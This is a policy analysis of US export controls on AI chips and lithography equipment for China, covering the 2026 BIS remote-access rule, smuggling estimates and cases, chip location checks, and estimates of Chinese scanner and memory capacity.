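| Servicing | Needs the maker's engineers, parts and updates | Data centres do most of it themselves |
| Concealment | Hard to move or install unnoticed | Smugglers have labelled shipments as tea or toys |
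| How soon a control bites | Slowly, because installed machines keep working | Within months |
| How long one refused sale matters | Many years | A few years |
| Leverage after delivery | Withholding service, parts or updates | Withholding the next chips, or ending a rental |

The chip total comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. According to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026), the institute assumes smugglers will bring 276,000 chips into China in 2026, or 4% of what American chip companies planned to make. That implies planned production of about 6.9 million chips, some 21,000 for every lithography machine ASML sold in 2025. The price comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research organisation Epoch AI, which lists two alleged cases at about $25,000 per H100. Buyers in China may pay up to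 twice as much.

Nvidia had an estimated 80–95% of the AI chip market in 2025, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025). But Nvidia mostly sells to companies that build servers, and those servers may pass through several distributors and resellers, so an exporter can know its own customer well and still not know where the chips end up.

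Controls on AI chips take effect faster than controls on equipment. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, roughly 60% of the world's AI computing power is less than a year old. If a country could not buy, rent or make any new chips, its share of the total would fall by more than half within a year.

Refusing to sell a scanner has little effect in the first year, because the buyer's fabs still have their old ones. But the refusal matters for much longer, because scanners last a long time. Only 26 of the 340 EUV machines on ASML's list have been retired.

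Losing track of a scanner is also a much bigger mistake than losing track of a chip. In the earlier example, misusing a scanner registered for 28 nm chips gave an advanced fab about 288,000 working processors a year. All the diversion cases in Epoch AI's study total about 157,000 chips over two years, although the fab's processors would be weaker than the diverted chips.

### How chip controls work now

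Before November 2026, companies needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it operated (Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026)). The US government still bars Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell and Rubin generations, from China.

BIS has relaxed the rules for the older H200, and since January 2026 it has considered applications to sell the chip to China case by case. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, the exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half of what American customers receive. The American government takes 25% of the sales. The conditions have made approval difficult, and Beijing is reportedly reluctant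 to let companies buy the chips, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026).

Chinese companies could also rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. A customer in Shenzhen could log in to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and train a model on chips that had never entered China. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in 2026 that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

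On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule that brings such rentals under export controls, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

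A chip's TPP is the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does just under 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, close to the 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An earlier White House estimate, which equated 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 chips, implies the same TPP per chip (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). The threshold is far below the 10,000 or more processors needed to train a leading model.

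Suppose a data centre in Johor rents 1,000 H100s to a company in Shenzhen. That is about 15.8 million TPP, so anyone who knowingly supplies the data centre with more chips for this purpose needs a licence. The operator can't avoid the rule by splitting the chips between two sites and running them as one pool, because BIS counts linked sites together. But a Chinese company that rented 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators might stay under the threshold. It could use those chips to run finished models, though not easily to train a leading one.

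The rule relies heavily on what suppliers know about a data centre's customers. Suppliers have to ask the data centre whether anyone in China owns or controls those customers, even indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the restricted use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company.

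The licence requirement can also apply to chips after delivery. If the data centre in Johor takes on its Chinese customer a year after the chips arrive, it needs permission for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). BIS still has to find out about the change, as it would if a scanner switched from making car chips to making AI processors. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future chips.

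BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to users, as long as someone files a report.

Other parts of the rule address chip diversion. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient is American-owned. Suppliers that use this exemption must report each month who received which chips, how many, and where they went, according to the National Law Review (2026). These reports will in effect give BIS part of a chip register. Holland & Knight adds the United Arab Emirates to the list of countries, with an exception for preapproved companies, but the National Law Review and Morrison Foerster name only the five. BIS also says it may impose import restrictions or other penalties on countries that tolerate evasion (Legal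 500, *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips*, 2026).

The rule places stricter duties on foundries, which make chips that other companies design, and on the firms that package the chips. BIS already presumed that certain advanced chips were meant for data centres and therefore needed a licence. Foundries and packagers now have fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer, or its parent company, is in China or another country of concern. In most such cases, they can do so only if BIS has approved or authorised the designer.

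Grunewald and Fist cite reports that TSMC made 2–3 million processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon that go into finished chips) in Taiwan for Huawei's Ascend line, even though a 2020 American rule was supposed to stop foreign fabs from supplying the company. That would be enough for 750,000 to 1.1 million of Huawei's 910C chips. Because TSMC made the dies, Huawei did not need to buy Nvidia's chips or have its own EUV scanner.

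BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The rule would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into tiers with different limits. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, this left a gap of about a year in which Chinese companies outside China could receive advanced chips. The guidance that closed the gap did not require data centres to stop using the chips they already had.

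The new rule may not survive in its current form. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). That history would help anyone challenging the rule in court. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. In early December, Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) still described the same main terms that BIS had released.

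### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips. Researchers extrapolate from the cases that journalists and prosecutors have found, and their ranges are very wide.

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, but thought the number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In one part of their model, they multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. They also searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for restricted chips or servers. Some of these were probably fake, and the largest deals would not appear on such sites.

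Epoch AI estimates that the total had reached the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power at the time. The study combines two methods:

- **Diversion.** This starts with alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It makes allowance for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, then scales up for cases nobody detected. The result is about 530,000.
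- **Resale.** This estimates how many sellers operate in China and how much each one sells, then adds chips that buyers import without a dealer. The result is about 700,000.

The biggest unknown in the diversion method is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The resale method is not fully independent, because it uses some of the same cases as the diversion method and part of its model comes from Grunewald and Fist. An estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, also builds on their work. Because of this overlap, the agreement between these figures is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it appears.

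In November 2026, SemiAnalysis gave a higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips by dividing it by the rated power of each chip. SemiAnalysis has not published its method. If its figure includes the power used by cooling and the rest of each server, the number of chips would be much lower.

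Direct evidence covers far fewer chips. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia (Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*). Trade statistics suggest much more: China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the gap, though the two countries' customs offices may record the same shipment differently.

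Grunewald and Fist describe a case of smugglers getting past checks. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and rented space in a data centre, so that the chips would be there if Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. A few weeks later, the chips left for China.

In a larger case, American prosecutors allege that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in 2025. The defendants, who have not been convicted, allegedly showed inspectors replica servers. At the time of Grunewald and Fist's study, BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

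### Checking where a chip is

Grunewald and Fist want chip designers to add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. BIS could make regular proof a condition of the export licence. The check would use the same method as the tracking device for scanners described earlier, timing the chip's replies to a server.

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 300 kilometres each way, so the chip could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. The checks therefore need servers near the places where chips are supposed to be, especially close to China's borders.

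Checking for each chip's secret key would have caught replica servers, because a replica with copied labels would still lack the missing chips' keys. This method would also let BIS check thousands of chips without sending its one officer to each data centre.

A smuggler can avoid a location check by taking the chip offline. BIS would then know that the chip had stopped responding and who last owned it, but not where it was. The chip would keep working unless its designer had made it stop without regular checks. Software could in principle add the check to chips already sold, but the owner of a smuggled chip has no reason to install it. Location checks also don't detect remote rentals, since a customer in Shenzhen could use a chip in Johor that passes every check. To identify such customers, BIS needs the data centre's customer records.

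Rentals have an advantage over sales because the data centre can cut off access at once if a government objects to a customer, and the customer is left with no hardware. A government that could reliably identify the customers might therefore prefer to allow some renting. The case-by-case reviews in the November rule make that possible.

### How the two controls depend on each other

Equipment controls achieve less if China can get the chips some other way. Suppose a Chinese fab got 24 good processors from each wafer, as in the earlier example, and each was as fast as an H100. It would need 27,500 wafers to match the 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers may have brought in. Its actual processors would be slower, so it would need more wafers than that.

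Renting chips reduces the effect further, although nobody knows by how much. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million H100s, counting bought, smuggled, domestically made and rented chips. It lists remote access as one of the largest uncertainties in that estimate. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs in the published models of Moonshot and DeepSeek that both companies had trained on Blackwell chips (Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*). It is impossible to tell from the models whether those chips were smuggled into China or rented abroad.

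Chip controls achieve less if China can make its own chips. According to Expansión, the Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it exported no AI chips to China and nobody smuggled any. An advantage that large is possible only while Chinese fabs can't make up the difference, and limited access to equipment is a large part of the reason they can't.

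Chip controls also give Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from domestic suppliers. If those suppliers can buy all the machines they want, a ban on chips may delay China only until they build more fabs. Equipment controls limit how much the suppliers can expand to meet the extra demand. The two policies therefore work best together, because chip controls limit China's computing power now and equipment controls limit how quickly it can replace the missing chips.

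### Would selling chips slow down Chinese production?

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, argued that the restrictions were backfiring by encouraging Chinese competitors to develop, and he lobbied Washington to let Nvidia sell to China. On this view, each Nvidia chip sold in China is a sale that Huawei loses. Huawei then has less money for research, and Chinese engineers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips instead of Huawei's. Huang also had a commercial interest in these sales.

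Some evidence supports him. Chinese chips are improving, and Huawei says its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. Software is also an obstacle for Huawei, because training on Chinese chips can take more time and engineering. According to Grunewald and Fist, only two of 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. If Nvidia's chips were freely available, many developers would probably keep choosing them.

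The main reply is that Huawei's sales have been limited by production rather than demand. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while about one million Nvidia chips legally entered China (Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, Nvidia's sales add to China's computing power without taking much business from Huawei. But these figures are old, and the reply gets weaker as Chinese production grows.

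China itself also protects Huawei's market. After the US again allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, China restricted its import. China still discourages companies from buying American AI chips, although it made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The Chinese government can limit Nvidia's sales to secure customers for domestic chips, even when the US allows those sales.

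Washington has also tried to shrink Huawei's market without selling China anything. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American export rules (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). The warning may discourage buyers outside China, but it is unlikely to deter many inside the country.

Who is right depends largely on whether SMIC can get more chipmaking machines. If it can't, extra orders for Huawei's chips will mostly raise prices and lengthen waiting lists, and selling Nvidia chips to China will do little to slow domestic production. Huang's argument is much stronger if SMIC can buy the machines or China can build them, because the extra orders will then pay for new fabs.

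## How far a limit on equipment limits computing power

Refusing to sell SMIC new scanners holds back China's computing power only if scanners are what limits its output of AI chips. A rough formula shows how much a given number of scanners could produce:

Working chips a year = scanners × operating hours × wafer exposures an hour ÷ exposures per finished wafer × chips per wafer × yield × share of capacity given to AI

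An exposure here means one pass of the scanner over a whole wafer to print one pattern. Each layer that needs lithography takes at least one exposure, and multi-patterning adds more. Operating hours are the hours in a year when the scanner is printing. Yield is the share of chips that work. The last term accounts for wafers used for phones, cars and other products.

### What one scanner could print in a year

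This illustrative example uses one NXT:1980i, the immersion scanner that Chinese fabs have bought most, under ideal conditions.

| Term | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners | 1 | One NXT:1980i |
| Operating hours | 8,760 | Every hour of the year |
| Wafer exposures an hour | 275 | Lower end of a 275–330 range |
| Exposures per finished wafer | 100 | More than 80 lithography steps, plus repeats |
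| Chips per wafer | 60 | Processors the size of an H100 |
| Yield | 40% | Highest reported figure for Huawei's AI chips |
| Share given to AI | 100% | No phones or other products |

The scanner makes about 2.4 million exposures a year, the same theoretical ceiling Fedasiuk and Torres give for this type of machine. That is enough for about 24,000 finished wafers, which hold 1.45 million processors. At a 40% yield, 578,000 of them work.

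The number of exposures per wafer is the least certain input. Fedasiuk and Torres count more than 80 lithography steps in a modern 7 nm chip, and say that a fab without EUV has to double or quadruple the dozen or so most critical ones. Starting from 80, doubling twelve steps gives 92 exposures and quadrupling them gives 116, so 100 is a round number in between. But many of the other steps print larger features, which a fab can print on older scanners. If half the exposures moved to other machines, the NXT:1980i could support twice as many wafers, so the result is a ceiling only if that scanner does all the printing.

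Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chip joins two processors in one package and has nearly 80% of an H100's performance, according to TrendForce. Industry sources told CSIS, a Washington think tank, that about 75% of 910Cs survive packaging, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. At that rate, the 578,000 working processors would make about 217,000 910Cs.

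### What a low yield costs the chipmaker

Reported yields for these chips range from 20% to 40%. TrendForce cites a *Financial Times* report that Huawei doubled its yield to nearly 40% within a year, making the production line profitable for the first time. The Japanese bank Mizuho estimated about 30% for the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Wccftech gives 20% for SMIC's 7 nm process, but this counts only fully functional chips. Chipmakers often sell a chip with a few faulty cores as a slower model.

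Some of the disagreement may come from counting different things. If 40% of processors work and 75% of packages survive, the combined yield is 30%, which is Mizuho's figure.

The next table repeats the calculation at different yields. The 80% row stands for a mature process on better equipment. The last column is based on a cost of $20,000 per finished wafer.

| Yield | Working processors per wafer | Working processors per scanner a year | Wafer cost per working processor |
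|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 289,000 | $1,667 |
| 40% | 24 | 578,000 | $833 |
| 80% | 48 | 1,156,000 | $417 |

A yield of 40% instead of 80% adds about $400 to the cost of each processor, which is small compared with the price of about $25,000 for an H100, a product in the same class. The lost output matters more, because SMIC needs twice as many wafers and twice as much scanner time to make the same number of chips.

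Multi-patterning takes still more scanner time. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese fabs need one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. At half the yield, that comes to three to four times as much scanner time per working chip.

The cost of the extra exposures themselves is manageable. Chris Mack, a lithography expert who co-founded the company Fractilia, says the industry's rule of thumb was that three immersion exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and that EUV became cheaper at four. But he explains in Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* that small alignment errors accumulate with every exposure. Designers can leave more space around each feature to prevent faults, but this makes the chip larger. If each processor grew by 20%, a wafer that held sixty would hold fifty.

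### Why real output is far below the ceiling

Chinese fabs have imported about 270 NXT:1980i scanners, which could print at most about 156 million working AI processors a year. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, Huawei's target for 2026 was 1.6 million. That is about 1% of the maximum, and three scanners could in theory print that many.

No fab runs a scanner every hour of the year. Scanners break down, sit idle without wafers, and need recalibration and test runs. Fedasiuk and Torres say immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months. A scanner also loses time whenever the fab changes the mask or has to align a difficult layer more carefully.

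Many of the 270 scanners also belong to memory makers and to fabs that make older chips, rather than to SMIC's advanced lines. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* suggests that SMIC may have fewer good immersion scanners than TSMC, which would slow production of large chips like Huawei's. This is a guess, but China could have plenty of scanners while its most advanced fab is short of them.

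An advanced fab also needs enough of every other type of machine, such as the ion implanters that SMIC once called its bottleneck. SMIC makes phone processors for Huawei on the same 7 nm process as AI chips, so AI chips get only part of that capacity.

Even so, these losses would have to be enormous for the number of scanners in China to be the limit. If each scanner achieved only a tenth of the ceiling, Huawei could still meet its target with fewer than thirty. In 2026, other equipment, memory and how China divides its scanners between fabs were probably holding Huawei back more than the total number of scanners. A ban on new scanners would therefore have its main effect later, once China had solved some of those other problems.

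### A forecast based on China's scanners

The think tank study *DUV Immersion Lithography* (2026) examines what would happen then. Nicholas Brown, a former US export control official, and Saif Khan, who advised the White House and the Commerce Department on technology policy, wrote the study. The Center for Technology & Statecraft (CTS) in Washington published it on 26 September, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备*. Brown and Khan call for a complete ban on selling immersion scanners to China.

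They first estimated that Chinese-owned fabs imported about 343 of ASML's immersion scanners between 2012 and early 2026, including about 90 in each of 2024 and 2025. They then calculated how many AI chips those scanners could support if nothing else limited production.

Brown told ChinaTalk in October 2026 that the assumptions were that China learns to make its own etching and deposition machines, moves every scanner to its most advanced fabs, and uses them only for AI chips, not phones. Even then, he said, China's current scanners could support only about a tenth of US production and could not match it through 2035.

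Most of these assumptions favour China, so real output should be lower. But the estimate could be too low if Brown is wrong to expect that China won't build enough good immersion scanners of its own until some way into the 2030s. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also suggests the mid-2030s in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Analysts at the bank UBS, however, expect volume production within two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*.

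The figure of a tenth is hard to reconcile with another of the study's estimates. Brown and Khan think one NXT:1980i, in a fab with enough other equipment, might support production of more than 100,000 chips equivalent to the Ascend 910C each year (Lianhe Zaobao). This is about half the ceiling calculated above, so it is plausible. But at that rate, 270 of these scanners would support production of 27 million 910Cs a year, equivalent to nearly 22 million H100s.

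ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria puts total US computing power at more than 30 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's growth rate implies that about 60% of the world's computing power is less than a year old. If the same is true of the US, it added roughly 18 million H100-equivalents in the past year. China's scanners could therefore support somewhat more computing power than the US added.

One explanation is that Brown is comparing China's fixed number of scanners with US production several years from now. If US additions kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would reach ten times China's 22 million in less than three years. Another explanation is that the single-scanner estimate counts only processors, whereas some scanners in the national estimate are set aside for memory. Either way, the one-tenth figure depends heavily on how fast US production grows, and it is not a limit that China had reached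 in 2026.

### What near-parity would require

Brown also considered what would happen if China kept importing about 90 scanners a year. He told ChinaTalk that in some scenarios China could approach or even match US production within ten years.

More scanners alone wouldn't be enough for China to match US production. Another 900 would bring its total to about 1,240, or 3.6 times as many as now. If the current scanners support output equal to a tenth of US production, 1,240 would support a little over a third. Brown's scenarios close the remaining gap by assuming that US production tapers off while China's accelerates and Beijing gives AI chips priority. He claims only that this is possible.

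It is also uncertain whether imports will continue at that rate. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, then to 19% and 14% in the first two quarters of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. Part of the 2024 peak came from delayed orders.

*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, disputes the need to hurry. It argues that time favors Washington because the chips China can make with its present scanners will become obsolete. That fits the scenario in which US production keeps growing quickly. The argument is less reassuring if US production tapers off, or if older chips turn out to be enough for China's purposes.

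### How many scanners are there, and what share did China buy?

Tom's Hardware finds the total of 343 plausible but notes that nobody can reconstruct the yearly purchases from ASML's published accounts. ASML sold 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024 and 131 in 2025, so the study's figures would mean China bought 70% and 68% of them. Fedasiuk and Torres's similar estimate for 2024 starts from that 70% share, so if Brown and Khan also relied on that share, the agreement between the two estimates adds little support for either.

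Published figures for China's share of ASML's sales range from 36% to 70% for the same year because they count different things:

| Share in 2024 | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 36% | All of ASML's revenue, including servicing |
| 41% | Revenue from machines of every type |
| 70% | Number of immersion scanners |

China's share is highest for immersion scanners because it can't buy EUV machines, which bring in a large part of ASML's revenue. The fall in its share of system sales in 2026 therefore doesn't prove that it had stopped buying immersion scanners. Brown and Khan put its share of these scanners at 60–70% over a period that includes the first quarter of 2026, when China accounted for 19% of system sales.

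Counts of the machines in China differ less. Brown and Khan leave out foreign-owned fabs and do not subtract scanners that owners have retired or re-exported (Lianhe Zaobao). @lithos_graphein estimates nearly the same number, 350, but for machines "in operation". According to Tom's Hardware, it is unclear how many of the newer machines still run. Chinese companies can also buy used scanners, which ASML's sales figures wouldn't show.

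The sources also disagree about the models of the 28 scanners more advanced than the NXT:1980i, but this smaller disagreement doesn't affect the total. Tom's Hardware lists 22 NXT:2050i and six NXT:2000i machines, while Lianhe Zaobao gives the models as the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i.

### Why memory may limit output first

The formula stops at the processor. An AI chip also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a company can finish only as many AI chips as the scarcer of the two parts allows:

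Finished AI chips = the smaller of (processors ÷ processors per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Suppose Huawei has enough processors for 800,000 chips and each chip needs eight memory stacks, for a total of 6.4 million stacks. If it can get only 3.2 million, it can finish 400,000 chips, and half the processors will sit in storage. More scanners in SMIC's processor fabs would only increase the number of processors in storage.

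The stacks are hard to make because one bad layer can ruin the stack. If a maker bonds eight memory chips together and each bond succeeds 95% of the time, only about 66% of the stacks will work. Makers also lose some memory chips to defects before stacking.

In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues identified memory as the bottleneck for Huawei. Epoch AI also calls memory the key bottleneck and expects that China's growing memory production won't be enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

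China can make some of this memory on machines it already has. Brown told ChinaTalk that the NXT:1980i is good enough for HBM2E, an older generation, and perhaps for some HBM3. But using these scanners for memory leaves fewer for processors. For now, denying China equipment for memory fabs may limit its computing power more than denying it another scanner for a processor fab.

### How many AI chips China makes and has

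Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 cluster around 700,000–800,000 chips. Mizuho predicted shipments of 700,000 across all Ascend models (TechNode), and Fedasiuk and Torres cite reports of 800,000. But *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, describes 800,000 as double the highest public estimates.

The sources may be counting different things. Each 910C contains two processors, so 400,000 finished chips contain 800,000 processors. Shipments can also exceed production. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, most of Huawei's 2025 shipments came from its stockpile of TSMC-made processors, so those shipments are a poor measure of what SMIC can produce with its scanners. The target of 1.6 million processors for 2026 is a better test, because that stockpile is running out.

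China produces little computing power compared with American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia this year. CFR reaches a similar 4% for 2026, even assuming that Huawei makes two million chips. For 2027, CFR forecasts that Huawei will make four million chips but only 2% as much computing power as Nvidia, which implies that Nvidia's output of computing power will at least quadruple in a year. Fedasiuk and Torres put China's production at 1–2% of the capacity of the whole US-led chip industry, rather than of Nvidia's alone.

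Sources also disagree about individual chips. TrendForce puts the 910C at nearly 80% of an H100's performance on 16-bit numbers, while Epoch AI puts the newer Ascend 950 at only about half of an H100's performance. A newer flagship should not be slower, so the two comparisons probably use different number formats. An H100 performs twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

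China's total computing power is larger than its production suggests, because it also includes foreign chips. Zakaria said in the ChinaTalk interview that China had about one million H100-equivalents in Chinese-designed chips at home, and could access almost another million in data centres abroad. ChinaTalk's broader total of 2.8 million also includes foreign chips that China has bought or smuggled. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies a total of about two million at the end of 2025. The US has more than 30 million, at least ten times each of these totals.

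### How many years a cut takes to show

A fab has to install and test a new ASML scanner before using it to make AI chips. TSMC takes 90–100 days to finish a 7 nm wafer, and SMIC takes roughly twice as long, according to 3DTested. Advanced packaging takes another 30–60 days, so SMIC needs about seven to nine months from the first exposure to a finished chip. Installation adds to this delay, so withholding a scanner reduces the supply of finished chips about a year after ASML would have delivered it.

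The effect then grows slowly, because each year's lost imports are small compared with the number of scanners already there. The table compares a complete stop in sales with continued imports of 90 a year, assuming that no scanners wear out.

| Years after sales stop | Scanners without imports | Scanners with imports | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 343 | 433 | 21% |
| 2 | 343 | 523 | 34% |
| 4 | 343 | 703 | 51% |
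| 10 | 343 | 1,243 | 72% |

After about four years, China would have half as many scanners as it otherwise would. Installation and production take another year, so its output of finished chips would be half what it otherwise would be after about five years, provided that scanners were the limit by then. As long as memory or other equipment is the tighter limit, a ban on scanners may have almost no effect on the number of AI chips.

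Buyers can lengthen the delay by stockpiling. If Chinese companies have bought more scanners than they have installed, they can keep expanding after sales stop. They can also place orders during the months that a measure like the MATCH Act gives allies to respond.

Ending maintenance could work faster. CNAS (2025) expects it would significantly degrade China's immersion scanners in a year. That depends on how well Chinese engineers could maintain the machines themselves.

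### What the ceiling leaves out

A cut in equipment limits how fast China's computing power can grow but does not reduce what it already has. If Huawei met its 2026 target of 1.6 million processors, they would make 800,000 packages, of which about 600,000 would work. Each would have 80% of the computing power of an H100, so together they would add 480,000 H100-equivalents. Even if production then stayed flat for five years, China would gain 2.4 million H100-equivalents, nearly doubling the 2.8 million it can already use.

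Old chips eventually fail or become too expensive to run, so the real increase would be somewhat smaller. Imports, smuggling and renting computing power abroad would add to it, whatever happens to SMIC's scanners.

**Better chip designs** let a fab get more computing power out of the same wafers. For example, a designer can use several small processors instead of one large one, so that a fault ruins less silicon. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) suggests that smaller processors and advanced packaging could give Chinese companies reasonable yields and large volumes.

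The gain follows from a simple yield model in which faults land at random. If 40% of full-size processors work, about 63% of half-size ones do, because a full-size processor works only if both its halves are free of faults, and 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.4. A wafer then yields 76 good halves, enough for 38 full-size processors instead of 24. That is nearly 60% more without another scanner, although joining the halves takes up area on each chip and causes packaging losses.

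Chinese chips have also improved in memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between a chip's memory and its processor. Their bandwidth grew about 24% a year between 2017 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, doubling roughly every three years. Nvidia's B200 still has almost twice the bandwidth of the 910C. Past gains may overstate what China can do alone, because some of these chips contained processors made by TSMC.

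Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia in overall performance until at least 2030. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* warns against assuming that China must follow the Western path from DUV to EUV. CSIS expects China to look for ways around the existing choke points, and a forecast based on scanners can't include those workarounds.

**More efficient algorithms** also weaken a limit on equipment. Suppose the limit leaves a country with a tenth of the chips it would otherwise have. At the slow end of Barnett's range, where the compute required falls 3-fold a year, better algorithms would make up for the shortfall in about two years. At the fast end, where it falls 60-fold a year, they would take about seven months.

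American developers would benefit from the same improvements in algorithms. If both countries use equally good algorithms, a country with a tenth of the other's chips still has a tenth of its effective computing power, however capable its models become. It can train fewer models, run fewer copies of them and serve fewer customers. A developer with more chips can also run more experiments to find the next improvement, and may keep the results secret, which would widen the gap.

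A limit on scanners can therefore give years of benefit to a government that wants to stay ahead of China, even while Chinese AI improves quickly. It is much less useful for an international agreement meant to keep everyone below a dangerous level of capability, because the permitted amount of compute has to fall each year while the chips already made remain in use.

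## Replacement equipment and the costs of cutting off sales

A limit on equipment works only until the restricted country can build equally good machines itself. China has made much more progress on some types than others. Its companies sell etching and deposition machines in large numbers, and one began making immersion scanners in 2026. Its best-documented EUV machine is a prototype that can generate EUV light but, according to published evidence, has not made a chip.

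### Etching, deposition and cleaning

Chinese fabs bought 35% of their equipment from domestic makers in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. These figures come from China's semiconductor industry association, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The domestic share was over 40% for etching and deposition, 25% for measuring equipment, and 18% for lithography. Bernstein estimates a lower share for the whole market, just over a quarter in 2026, probably because it counts differently.

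Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, had revenue of 27.1 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 6 billion in all of 2020. In 2025 it overtook KLA to become the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment. ACM Research, which specialises in cleaning machines, had sales of $901 million in 2025 and expected up to $1.18 billion in 2026.

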